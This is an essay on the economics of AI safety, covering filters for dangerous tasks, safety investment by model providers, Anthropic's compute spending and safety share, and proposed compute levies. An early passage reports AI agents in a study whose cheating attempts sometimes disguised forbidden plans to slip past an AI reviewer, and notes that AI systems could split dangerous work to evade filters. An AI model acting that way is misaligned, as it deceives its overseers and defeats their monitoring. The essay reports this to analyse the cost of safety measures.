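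The harder problem is recognising the dangerous tasks. Suppose one task in a thousand is dangerous, all tasks normally cost the same, and a filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. About 1.1 percent of all tasks would be flagged and cost a hundred times as much. More than nine tenths of the flagged tasks would be harmless, and the total bill would rise by 108 percent. To keep the increase below 20 percent, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless task in a thousand.

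The tasks that the filter misses limit how much safety the developer gets for this money. If the safeguards remove 99 percent of the danger from the tasks they cover, about 6 percent of the original danger remains, and five sixths of that comes from the missed tasks. Better safeguards would barely help, so the developer would need a better filter, possibly one that works against opponents who are trying to fool it. A user can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces, and an AI system may do the same. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 8 of the 39 cheating attempts disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an AI reviewer. None of these produced a top-scoring method, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

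Recognizing harmful actions matters less when they require a permission. A company gives only a few employees access to its bank account rather than trying to predict which payment an employee might steal. An AI developer could similarly let only its most expensive and trusted agents change training code or release a model. Restricting permissions doesn't work when an AI's answer is itself dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon.

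Concentrating the safety tax lowers it today, but the tax could still grow quickly. Stronger systems can probably do serious damage in more kinds of task. If total computing and the dangerous fraction both rose tenfold, spending on safeguards would rise a hundredfold, which is a slope of 2 on the logarithmic axes. (These are running costs, which the model of Jensen and colleagues leaves out.)

### When safety pays for itself

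Safety work can also make a product better. Bai and colleagues found that their alignment training improved the programming ability of models that had first learned from code, and they saw little reason to release a model without it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, argues that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model, at least for the tasks of OpenAI's customers.

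If theta is negative in the equations of Jensen and colleagues, Claim 1 is instead an argument against making compute more expensive. In their model, safety work never improves the product. When safety work does improve a product, the developer has a commercial reason to do it without a regulator's persuasion. Public policy has to deal with the safety work that customers won't pay for.

### A provider, its clients and the cost of accidents

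Everyday accidents fall somewhere in between, because they cost businesses money even when the company that built the AI system doesn't pay. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that rents an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine, but the provider bears neither loss directly.

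The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, and then bargains with each firm over the fee. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use. Finally, the firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers. The avoidable accident cost for each unit a firm sells is

b/(k + n^ρ)^h.

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider collects, and k is the amount the firm adds. The power ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that the provider's data suits the firm's task less well than the firm's own. The constant b sets the size of the accident cost, and h measures how quickly accidents fall as safety data grows, so it plays much the same part as alpha. (Tsoy writes β for h.)

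The provider has a reason to invest because a safer model saves its clients money, and it can charge them for part of the saving. But it may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of that saving. As a made-up example, suppose there are ten firms, the provider gets half of each firm's gain through a flat subscription, safety data costs the same for everyone, and ρ is 0.5. Each firm wants the equivalent of 8 units of its own data. Tsoy's formulas then give the following result.

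| | What the market produces | What would maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Data the provider collects | 6.25 | 25 |
| Worth to each firm | 2.5 | 5 |
| Data each firm adds | 5.5 | 3 |
| Total cost of safety | About 60 | 54 |

Each firm is as safe in one column as in the other, because the firms make up for whatever the provider doesn't do. The provider's underinvestment only wastes money, and a modest subsidy for its safety work would replace the firms' own spending without making anyone safer. With enough clients, however, the provider may do so much safety work that the firms add nothing, and any shortfall in the provider's work then reduces safety.

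Competition between the firms improves safety in this model. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so the firms invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Shifting part of the existing legal liability to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on to its clients. If the firms all use a free, openly available AI model instead, total safety investment is generally lower, because no provider invests in safety that benefits them all.

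Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the results don't carry over to them. The provider recovers its investment because clients pay for safety, and clients pay because accidents cost them money. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

For everyday accidents, the formulas imply that a higher cost of running the model never increases safety investment. The firms then sell less, so the same amount of safety training protects fewer sales and is worth less to them. Greater capability doesn't cause accidents in this model, so theta is effectively zero, and the result agrees with Claim 1.

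The total number of accidents may still fall. Suppose the running cost rises by 60 percent, from 0.10 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 is the most any customer would pay. Suppose also that production costs are 0.3, h is 0.5, and the firms still add some safety data of their own. The percentages below are new calculations from Tsoy's formulas.

| Change in | Only running costs rise by 60% | Safety training also costs 60% more |
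|---|---|---|
| Sales | −10% | −10% |
| Safety investment | −7% | −32% |
| Avoidable accidents per sale | +4% | +21% |
| Avoidable accidents in total | −7% | +9% |

In the first case, each sale is slightly more dangerous, but sales fall enough to reduce accidents overall. In the second, the firms cut safety training so much that accidents increase even though people use the AI model less. A charge on running AI models could therefore reduce everyday accidents in circumstances where a charge on all compute would increase them.

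## What developers pay for compute and spend on safety

In the models, developers can buy as much compute as they like at a single price. Two sets of figures that Anthropic released in 2026 allow a comparison with a real developer. In September it reported how much of its research compute goes to safety, and on 26 October it published the prospectus for its share offering, which includes its compute bill.

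### Why AI can get cheaper while chips get more expensive

*Our latest work*, a list of publications by the research group Epoch AI, summarises two findings from May 2026 that suggest growing pressure on computing costs. Demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, and memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips. At that share, a 30 percent rise in memory prices would raise the component cost by almost 20 percent. The price of a chip would rise by less if the maker accepted a smaller profit margin.

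Electricity is another constraint. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of delays in connecting data centres to power and of possible chip shortages, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. In June, the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, International Business Times UK reports. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, which adds to its costs even if chip prices don't change.

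Meanwhile, the cost of a given task has fallen. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. The saving came partly from a lower price and partly from better efficiency, and Anthropic says it kept its profit margins.

The cost of a task can fall while chip rents rise, if each chip-hour's output grows faster than its rent. Better efficiency may even cause the higher rent. A chip-hour that completes four tasks instead of two can bring in more revenue, so companies will bid more for it, and the rent will rise if the supply of chips can't grow quickly.

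Users may still end up paying more because they use more tokens. The chief executive of the software company Box says in Kantrowitz (2026), *AI Budget Increases, Fable’s Potential, AI’s Cyber Frontier*, that its first AI feature used 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per task at launch and that its latest agents might use 1 million to 5 million. If a task grew from 20,000 tokens to 1 million, the price per token would have to fall by 98 percent to keep the cost the same.

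The effect of better efficiency on safety depends on which work benefits. If a chip-hour accomplishes twice as much in both safety and capability work, developers in the model of Jensen and colleagues behave as if the compute price had halved, so Claim 1 applies. If only capability work improves, developers become less safe at any positive theta, leaving aside the unstable cases mentioned earlier. In both earlier examples (theta of 2 and 0.5), doubling what a chip-hour achieves in capability work alone raises the chance of disaster from 19 to about 21 percent. A regulator that tracked only chip rents would miss this change. These percentages are new calculations from the model's equations.

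### Anthropic's compute bill

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). It spent more than that amount in the first half of 2026. The following table combines figures from Tom's Hardware and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

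| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Customers' share of compute spending, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Compute spending as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the prospectus as showing that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. This matches press reports. According to Hindustan Times, the bill for April to June rose by 300 percent in a year, which is equivalent to doubling twice. The amount of compute Anthropic used grew faster than its spending if the price it paid per unit fell over that year, and more slowly if the price rose.

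Gan also states that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The 27 percent is Anthropic's reported cost of revenue, $2.38 billion, divided by the whole compute bill. It is an upper limit, presumably because the cost of revenue can include things other than compute.

The other 73 percent or more covers training and research, but also free users and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. Customers' share fell even though Anthropic more than doubled its spending on serving them, because spending on everything else grew about fivefold.

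A developer's revenue gives some idea of how the prize for winning the race may be changing, though it isn't the prize itself. Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold between these two half-years. If the expected prize grew even half as fast, chip rents could have tripled and compute would still have become cheaper relative to the prize, which is the comparison that matters in the model.

Other developers divide their compute differently. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives estimates of total compute use by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These estimates combine research, training and serving users, so they help compare the size of developers' budgets but not their spending on safety.

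### Six percent of what?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces three measurements that the company wants to make public, including how it allocates compute. From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work received about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Gan uses the same figure.

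The safety figure is a share of research compute, not of all compute. If the week was typical of the first half of 2026, and if a dollar bought as much compute for safety as for other research, Anthropic spent roughly $350 million to $400 million on safety compute in those six months, or about 4 percent of its total compute bill. The estimate is rough because a single large training run could change the share in any one week.

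The definition of safety work matters as much as the denominator. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic considers its 6 percent figure conservative because it classified compute as capability compute when it advanced safety and capability equally. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regular disclosures under a stricter rule, which would count compute as capability compute if it had any positive effect on capability, even if it mainly served safety. Anthropic's share could be lower under that rule.

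Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented developer that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for programs that check customers' requests for misuse. If all of that other research is safety work, the developer could report that safety takes up 6 percent of its research compute, 4 percent of all its compute, or 8 percent of all its compute if it counts the misuse checks.

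These checks can be a large part of the cost of running safety measures. Mint reports that in August an automatic monitor screened every action by Anthropic's internal AI agents before they carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The safety tax can also include delays, which don't show up as safety compute. According to The Indian Express, the prospectus says that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

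In research that AI carried out itself, the safety share was about 12 percent, twice the overall figure. That would fit the idea, from experiments by Chen and colleagues, that compute can replace some of safety researchers' work. But Anthropic may just have happened to give its agents more safety projects that week.

Developers that devote 6 percent of their compute to safety can still pose very different levels of danger. Suppose two identical developers in the model of Jensen and colleagues each devote that share, with theta and d both at 0.5. If alpha equals beta, the equilibrium conditions imply that each has about a 1.5 percent chance of causing a disaster. If alpha is only about an eighth of beta, each has a 10 percent chance. (These are again new calculations.) Claim 1 implies that more expensive compute would make the race more dangerous in the first case and safer in the second.

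### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI had announced a much larger number in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

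Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the share of its compute going to safety would probably have shrunk, because the pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023. If a developer has 100,000 chips, gives 20,000 to safety work for four years, and doubles its total each year, safety gets 20 percent of the chips in the first year and 2.5 percent in the fourth, when the developer has 800,000. If the total quadrupled each year, as Anthropic's spending recently did, the share in the fourth year would be 0.3 percent.

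### Long contracts

Anthropic buys much of its compute years in advance. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes the main agreements, based on an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161 billion | Generally only if a party defaults |
| Google | At least $111 billion | No, it must pay for any shortfall |
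| Amazon | $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach |

About 80 percent of the $518 billion cannot be cancelled or must be paid regardless of use. Later totals are higher. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Published totals differ partly because some include agreements that still depend on conditions, so the difference between two totals is not a measure of new spending.

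If a developer has to pay for chip-hours even when it doesn't use them, a change in market rents doesn't change its bill. A higher rent would still raise the opportunity cost of using those hours if the contract let the developer rent them to someone else. Otherwise, a price change matters only when the developer signs or renews a contract.

A fast-growing developer soon gets most of its compute from new contracts. If Anthropic's compute keeps doubling every six months, three quarters of what it uses a year from now will be capacity it doesn't have today. However, Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. At the same rate of growth, its compute would grow to four to eight times its present level before the first orders placed at a new price arrived.

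This delay could keep a price change from affecting a short race. Gan's paper on allocation describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months. It takes the amount of compute over that period as given, because developers buy compute well before they use it. A price increase at the start of the 18 months would mostly affect compute that arrived near the end or later, although the amount of compute under cancellable contracts, such as Anthropic's with xAI, could change sooner.

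### When chips are scarce

In a shortage, a developer may want more compute than anyone will sell it at the going price. Suppose it can get only a million chip-hours at $2 each but values them at $5 each. If the price rises to $3, it still buys all of them and makes less profit. Only a price above $5 would make it buy less.

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the price of compute doesn't affect how developers divide it between safety and capability work, as long as the total quantity stays the same. An hour of either kind of work costs the same, so developers only compare what each hour would achieve. A price increase that leaves the quantity unchanged therefore doesn't make them safer or more dangerous.

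Anthropic's position somewhat resembles this example. It told investors that growth in AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", CNA reports, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was earning about $2 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. That average doesn't show what one more chip-hour would be worth, but a modest price rise seems unlikely to make the company want less compute.

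Money appears to be a weaker limit. Anthropic's prospectus reported $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, as thezvi notes. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Still, these holdings are small compared with Anthropic's commitments. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. A developer that could no longer raise money would have to buy less compute if the price rose.

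Even during an industry-wide shortage, a single developer can get more compute by paying more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half, so they can outbid other users. Sometimes they can also buy from a competitor, as Anthropic did from xAI. The assumption that developers buy freely at a known price may describe their long-term plans reasonably well, but it doesn't fit what they can buy in the short term.

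As the leading developers take a larger share of the world's compute, they will have fewer other buyers to outbid. Their growth will depend more on how many chips the industry can make. A price rise could increasingly transfer money to suppliers without reducing how much compute developers use.

### What would show that prices affect safety spending?

None of these disclosures links a change in the price of compute to safety spending. Anthropic's safety share covers only one week, so it can't show how spending responds to price. Data from several weeks wouldn't be enough either if the price and the need for safety work changed together. For example, a powerful new model could raise the rental price of compute by making it more valuable, and also lead developers to run more safety tests. Safety spending would then rise with the price even if the higher price did nothing to encourage the testing.

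To separate the two, researchers would need a price change with an outside cause. A jump in memory prices might provide one. A developer whose supply contract came up for renewal just after the jump would pay more, while a similar developer with a fixed price would not. Researchers could then compare how the two developers changed their use of compute.

They would need each developer's actual price for a standard unit of compute and how much compute it used for safety, capability and customers, classified by the same rules before and after the change. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing an allocation every two weeks, which would give 130 reports a year from five developers. But contract prices rarely change, so only a few of those reports would contain useful evidence about prices.

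Staff spending matters too, because a laboratory might respond to expensive compute by hiring people. One measure proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) is the capital share of research spending, the part that goes to things such as compute instead of wages. If this share and safety compute both fell after a price rise, the developer might have moved safety work from machines to people, in which case a count of chip-hours would overstate the loss of safety work.

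Good data on these responses would make it unnecessary to assume that developers behave as the model predicts, but estimating the effect on safety would still require knowing alpha, beta and theta. Suppose alpha and beta are both 0.5, and a 10 percent price rise makes developers cut safety compute by 4 percent and capability compute by 8 percent. The cut in safety compute would lower their safety odds by about 2 percent, and the cut in capability compute would raise them by about 4 percent times theta. Safety would improve if theta were above 0.5, which is half the threshold in Claim 1. If developers instead cut safety compute by 8 percent and capability compute by 4 percent, safety would improve only if theta were above 2.

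## Would a levy on all compute reduce the risk?

A government may have to decide on a compute levy before anyone has measured how developers respond to prices. The case for a levy as protection against an AI catastrophe rests on five premises:

1. Developers don't bear all the harm they risk causing.
2. The danger grows with the amount of compute they use.
3. A levy makes them use less compute for capability.
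4. It doesn't reduce safety work so much that the danger grows anyway.
5. The computing doesn't simply move to a country without a levy.

A levy also raises money, and a government that spent it on safety research might reduce the risk even if some of these premises were false.

### Do developers leave part of the harm to others?

In the worst AI disasters, the people who run AI companies would die along with everyone else, so they have some reason to be careful, but society as a whole has far more. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that US government agencies value a life at $10 million or more when they assess safety policies. At $10 million, a 1 percent risk of death costs each person $100,000, which adds up to $1 billion for a developer with 10,000 staff and $34 trillion for 340 million Americans.

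A better objection is that developers also leave much of the benefit to others. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, cite a large economic literature finding that most of the gains from new technologies go to people other than the innovators. If those gains exceed the harm, perhaps compute deserves a subsidy. But a catastrophe would destroy the gains too, so they also make safety more valuable. Suppose advanced AI would bring the rest of the world benefits worth 1,000. A levy that lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point would then preserve benefits worth 10 on average. Counting only these benefits, the levy would do more harm than good only if it also shrank them by more than about 1 percent.

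An alternative to a levy on compute is to charge developers for the harm itself, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies such taxes in a model where a single developer can release a system to everyone, test it on some users first, or hold it back. In that model, charging the developer for whatever harm occurs is enough if the developer and society agree about the risks.

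Making developers pay for the harm they cause stops working when the developer is more optimistic than society. In an invented example, a system is worth 60 to its users. Society expects it to do 100 of harm to everyone else, but the developer expects only 30. The developer expects to pay 30 and releases the system, even though society expects a net loss of 40. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because a company can't pay more than it has. A catastrophe might also leave nobody to collect damages.

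A regulator could instead charge developers in advance for the expected harm. In the example, a charge of 100 would stop the release. The difficulty is deciding how widely to test. A test can hurt people, but it also shows whether a wider release would be safe, and an optimistic developer overestimates the chance that it will be. To correct this exactly, the tax would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who would then pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate can correct for optimism only on average.

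Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer that a regulator limit the number of test users and then approve or forbid wider release. In the 2023 version of the paper, they found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and instead favoured testing combined with liability.

A compute levy avoids some of these problems. Developers pay it before any disaster, and they can respond to it without having an opinion about risk. But it doesn't correct a developer's overconfidence, because the levy on an hour of compute is the same for careless and careful work. The case for approval has its own weakness, since Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs and assume the regulator shares them. They also leave out races between developers and any danger that arises before release.

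### Does the danger grow with compute?

The harm from a chip-hour depends on what it is used for, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht lists drug discovery, weather forecasting and medical imaging among the uses of compute. A levy on all compute would charge a weather forecast at the same rate as a frontier training run.

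A narrower law isn't easy to write either. Albrecht expects any definition of taxable compute to be either so narrow that companies relabel their work or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. A bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 applies to data centres that devote at least 20 percent of their use to AI, but Lautz and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain how to determine that percentage. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) observe that electricity is a convenient tax base because utilities already measure it, but separating AI from other uses is much harder. They ask, for example, whether running a search engine counts as AI, since its results can later become training data.

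Supporters can reply that the most dangerous systems use enormous amounts of compute, so a rough size threshold might be enough to identify them. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff suggest stricter rules for companies that spend at least $2 billion a year on data centre services. Anthropic spent more than three times that on compute in 2025, while few weather services would come near the threshold. This limit would improve the levy, which would no longer apply to all compute.

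The bigger worry is that a levy, like export controls, gives developers a reason to get more out of the same compute. In the equations of Jensen and colleagues, if theta is 2 and alpha and beta are 0.5, methods that got 5 percent more capability from the same compute would cancel the safety gain from a 20 percent rise in the compute price. (This and the other calculations below from their equations are new.)

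### Who finally pays?

Legislators can decide who sends the levy to the government, but they can't decide who bears the burden. For a small levy, economists calculate the buyers' share of the burden by dividing the elasticity of supply by the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand, ignoring the minus sign on demand. In the earlier examples from the model, doubling the price roughly halves the compute that developers buy, so the elasticity of demand is about −1.

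Suppose chip factories are running at full capacity, so a 1 percent higher price brings only 0.25 percent more compute onto the market this year. Buyers then bear a fifth of the levy. A 20 percent levy raises their price by about 4 percent, and chip makers and cloud companies absorb the rest. After several years, new factories might allow a 1 percent higher price to bring 4 percent more compute onto the market. Buyers would then bear four fifths of the levy, and their price would rise by about 16 percent.

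Sellers have high enough profit margins to absorb a levy. CCIA, a technology industry association, says that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had a gross margin of 75 percent in its 2025 financial year. A levy that came out of Nvidia's profits would raise money without giving developers much reason to change what they do.

The same distinction helps make sense of some alarming figures about the tax that the Senate staff propose, which would take a low single-digit percentage of a data centre's gross receipts. Lautz and colleagues say that a 4 percent tax can equal 40 or even 200 percent of a company's net income. If an operator keeps $10 of every $100 it receives, the tax takes $4 of the $10. If it keeps only $2, the tax takes twice its profit. Michel (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*. Such a tax could ruin an operator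 that had thin margins and couldn't raise its prices. But if operators passed the whole tax on to developers, developers would pay only about 4 percent more for compute.

American legislators proposed several charges on data centres and AI companies in 2026, and Virginia enacted one. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* describes the new law, and Bloomberg Government's *California Data Center Bill Shows Skepticism of Development Costs* (2026) covers a bill in California.

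| Measure | What it charges | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia budget | $0.011 per kilowatt-hour that data centres use | In force since 1 July 2026 | BDO |
| Senate staff white paper | A low single-digit share of data centres' gross receipts | Proposal, August 2026 | Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff |
| Warner bill | Ends the immediate write-off of equipment for many AI data centres | Introduced July 2026 | Lautz and colleagues |
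| California Senate bill | Natural gas that data centres use to produce electricity | Bill, spring 2026 | Bloomberg Government |
| Sanders bill | A one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock | Introduced | Faivre and Cen |

These measures were not mainly meant to prevent a catastrophe. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, said the state's levy would make the industry pay "its fair share", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026).

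Virginia's levy is also small compared with the price of compute. Assuming a chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, the levy adds less than 2 cents, or about 0.8 percent, to an hour that rents for $2. Even if every developer in the world paid it, the chance of disaster in the earlier examples would change by only one or two hundredths of a percentage point. The state also refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year. The data centre industry reaches that limit at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, and computing beyond that doesn't increase its total tax.

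### A levy makes safety work more expensive too

A developer that pays $2 for a chip-hour plus a 40-cent levy has the same costs as one that pays $2.40 without a levy. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, it makes no difference who receives the money. A levy on all compute therefore raises the compute price to the extent that buyers bear it. By Claim 1, such an increase makes identical developers safer if and only if theta exceeds alpha/beta.

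In the earlier examples, a 20 percent levy that buyers bear in full lowers the chance of disaster from 19 to 18.7 percent if theta is 2 and raises it to 19.5 percent if theta is 0.5.

Economists usually recommend setting a corrective tax equal to the harm that one more unit of the taxed good does to others. Applying that rule to compute shows the problem with a single rate. The table below shows what happens, at the starting point of each example, when one developer spends one more dollar on compute and everyone else's purchases stay the same, assuming that a disaster would do the rest of the world harm equal to ten times the value of the prize.

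| One more dollar spent on | Theta = 2 | Theta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability compute | Adds $40 of expected harm | Adds $2.50 |
| Safety compute | Removes $10 | Removes $10 |
| Both, in the developer's current proportions | Adds $6.70 | Removes $1.70 |

With a theta of 2, the average dollar spent on compute does harm, so a levy is better than no levy. But it discourages a dollar that prevents $10 of harm as much as a dollar that causes $40 of harm, which is why some proposals would exempt safety work. With a theta of 0.5, the average dollar spent on compute makes the world safer, so the rule implies a subsidy. The bottom row is always consistent with Claim 1.

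Canale's measurements of ordinary faults fit the right-hand column, where a levy backfires, but nobody has measured theta for the most dangerous systems. Anyone who supports a levy for its direct effect on safety is assuming that theta is high.

### Would the computing move abroad?

Albrecht expects an American levy to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states, or anywhere else with cheap electricity and lower taxes. CCIA estimates that under an effective tax of 15.6 percent, AI data centre capacity worth about $450 billion of investment between 2026 and 2030 would be cancelled, delayed beyond 2030 or moved abroad. The industry loses business in all three cases, but the effects on safety differ. Cancelling a data centre reduces the world's compute and delaying one postpones an increase, while moving one abroad leaves the total unchanged and may also put the work beyond the reach of American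 safety rules.

Bayesian Investor, a blog whose author favours a temporary compute tax, replies that data centres take years to move and that latency, the delay before an answer reaches the user, limits where some of them can go. Latency mainly constrains serving customers, since training doesn't require quick replies to users. The time needed to move data centres also matters less for a fast-growing developer, which soon gets most of its compute from new capacity and can put much of that wherever it likes.

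A government could design a levy that is harder to escape. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for taxing tokens at the point of sale, so that the tax depends on where people use AI and not on where the data centre stands. That would miss most of the computing that matters for catastrophic risk, because no customer buys the tokens that a developer uses in its own research. A levy on the sale of advanced chips would also cover chips used abroad, unless buyers could get equally good ones from a seller outside the levy. The Senate staff have a plan for data centres in space, but they leave open how to treat foreign data centres.

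Fear of relocation can also keep a levy too low to matter. Great Falls Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax* reports that some Virginia lawmakers worried heavy taxation would drive the industry out of the state, and the final compromise kept the sales tax exemption for data centre equipment. The levy is due to end in June 2028 (Holland & Knight, 2026), while the exemption lasts through 2035, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026). Using the same 1.5 kilowatts as before, the levy on one chip would come to about $290 over two years. The exemption saves the buyer of a $30,000 chip $1,800 at an assumed sales tax rate of 6 percent, so Virginia still treats computing equipment more generously than ordinary purchases.

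Countries face the same temptation. Jensen and colleagues note that a government may regulate too little because it wants its own developers to beat those in rival countries. If the developers in one country can't move and those abroad don't pay the levy, it raises the price of compute for only one side, with the same uncertain effects as export controls.

### The dispute that Albrecht's essay started

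In 2026, people debated compute taxes mostly as a way to slow automation or to replace the revenue governments would lose if AI took people's jobs. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots. By the spring, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that more economists and investors were taking it seriously, according to PYMNTS's summary. Albrecht published his essay against the idea on 4 June.

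His main argument comes from a theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that a government that needs revenue should tax final consumption rather than the inputs to production. A tax on compute raises the cost of every product that depends on it, which makes the economy smaller before the government has redistributed anything. He adds that a tax on data centres is a tax on capital, which workers end up paying through lower wages. Because compute is a small part of the economy, a government would need a very high rate to raise substantial revenue, and the economic loss grows roughly with the square of the rate.

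The Cato Institute took up Albrecht's argument two weeks later. On the other side, according to TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued the previous December that advanced robotics and AI would undermine the conventional case against taxing capital. The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts that a compute tax is inefficient but thinks Albrecht is answering a different question. The blogger wants the tax for a short emergency in which AI has wiped out wages, other taxes are already near their limits, and the government is still a trillion dollars short. The "ruin" this tax is meant to avoid is a debt crisis and the political turmoil after it, not an AI disaster.

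Albrecht says little about safety in his essay. He is sceptical of arguments from externalities in general, because he thinks people can use them to justify whatever they already believe about AI. But he also states the standard rule that a corrective tax should equal the harm done to others. The theorem about inputs doesn't override that rule, because it concerns how a government can raise money efficiently, not what it should do about an input that endangers people.

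Albrecht's argument is still useful for estimating what a levy costs, but a rough calculation suggests that the cost needn't be decisive. The Senate staff put this year's data centre spending by the largest cloud companies at about $700 billion. Suppose a 20 percent levy applies to that amount, buyers bear all of it, and the elasticity of demand is −1. The standard approximation gives an economic loss of about $12 billion a year, or $60 billion over a five-year race. With a theta of 2, the levy lowers the chance of disaster by 0.3 percentage points, so it is worth the loss if a disaster would cost more than about $20 trillion. By Jones's figures, a disaster that killed 1 percent of Americans would cost $34 trillion. With a theta of 0.5, the country would lose the same $12 billion a year and the levy would raise the chance of disaster. Whether a safety levy raises or lowers the risk therefore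 matters much more than the inefficiency Albrecht describes.

### What could the revenue pay for?

Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and use the revenue to fund safety research. He doesn't answer, but most of the paper is about how much a society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, which is a closely related question.

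Jones starts from the value of a life. If avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, it is worth more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger will arrive sometime in the next two decades, that value could justify spending around 5 percent of GDP every year, provided the spending works. For comparison, Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

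In his model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk. After a period of years, an extinction either happens or doesn't. Its probability is

δ = δ₀·[(1 − φ) + φ·e^(−a·x)].

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, x is the amount spent, and a measures how well the spending works. (Jones writes α for a, which is different from the alpha of the compute model.) At the best level of spending, the ratio of spending to consumption is the product of the percentage by which 1 percent more spending lowers the risk, the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, which give a ratio of 1.8 percent.

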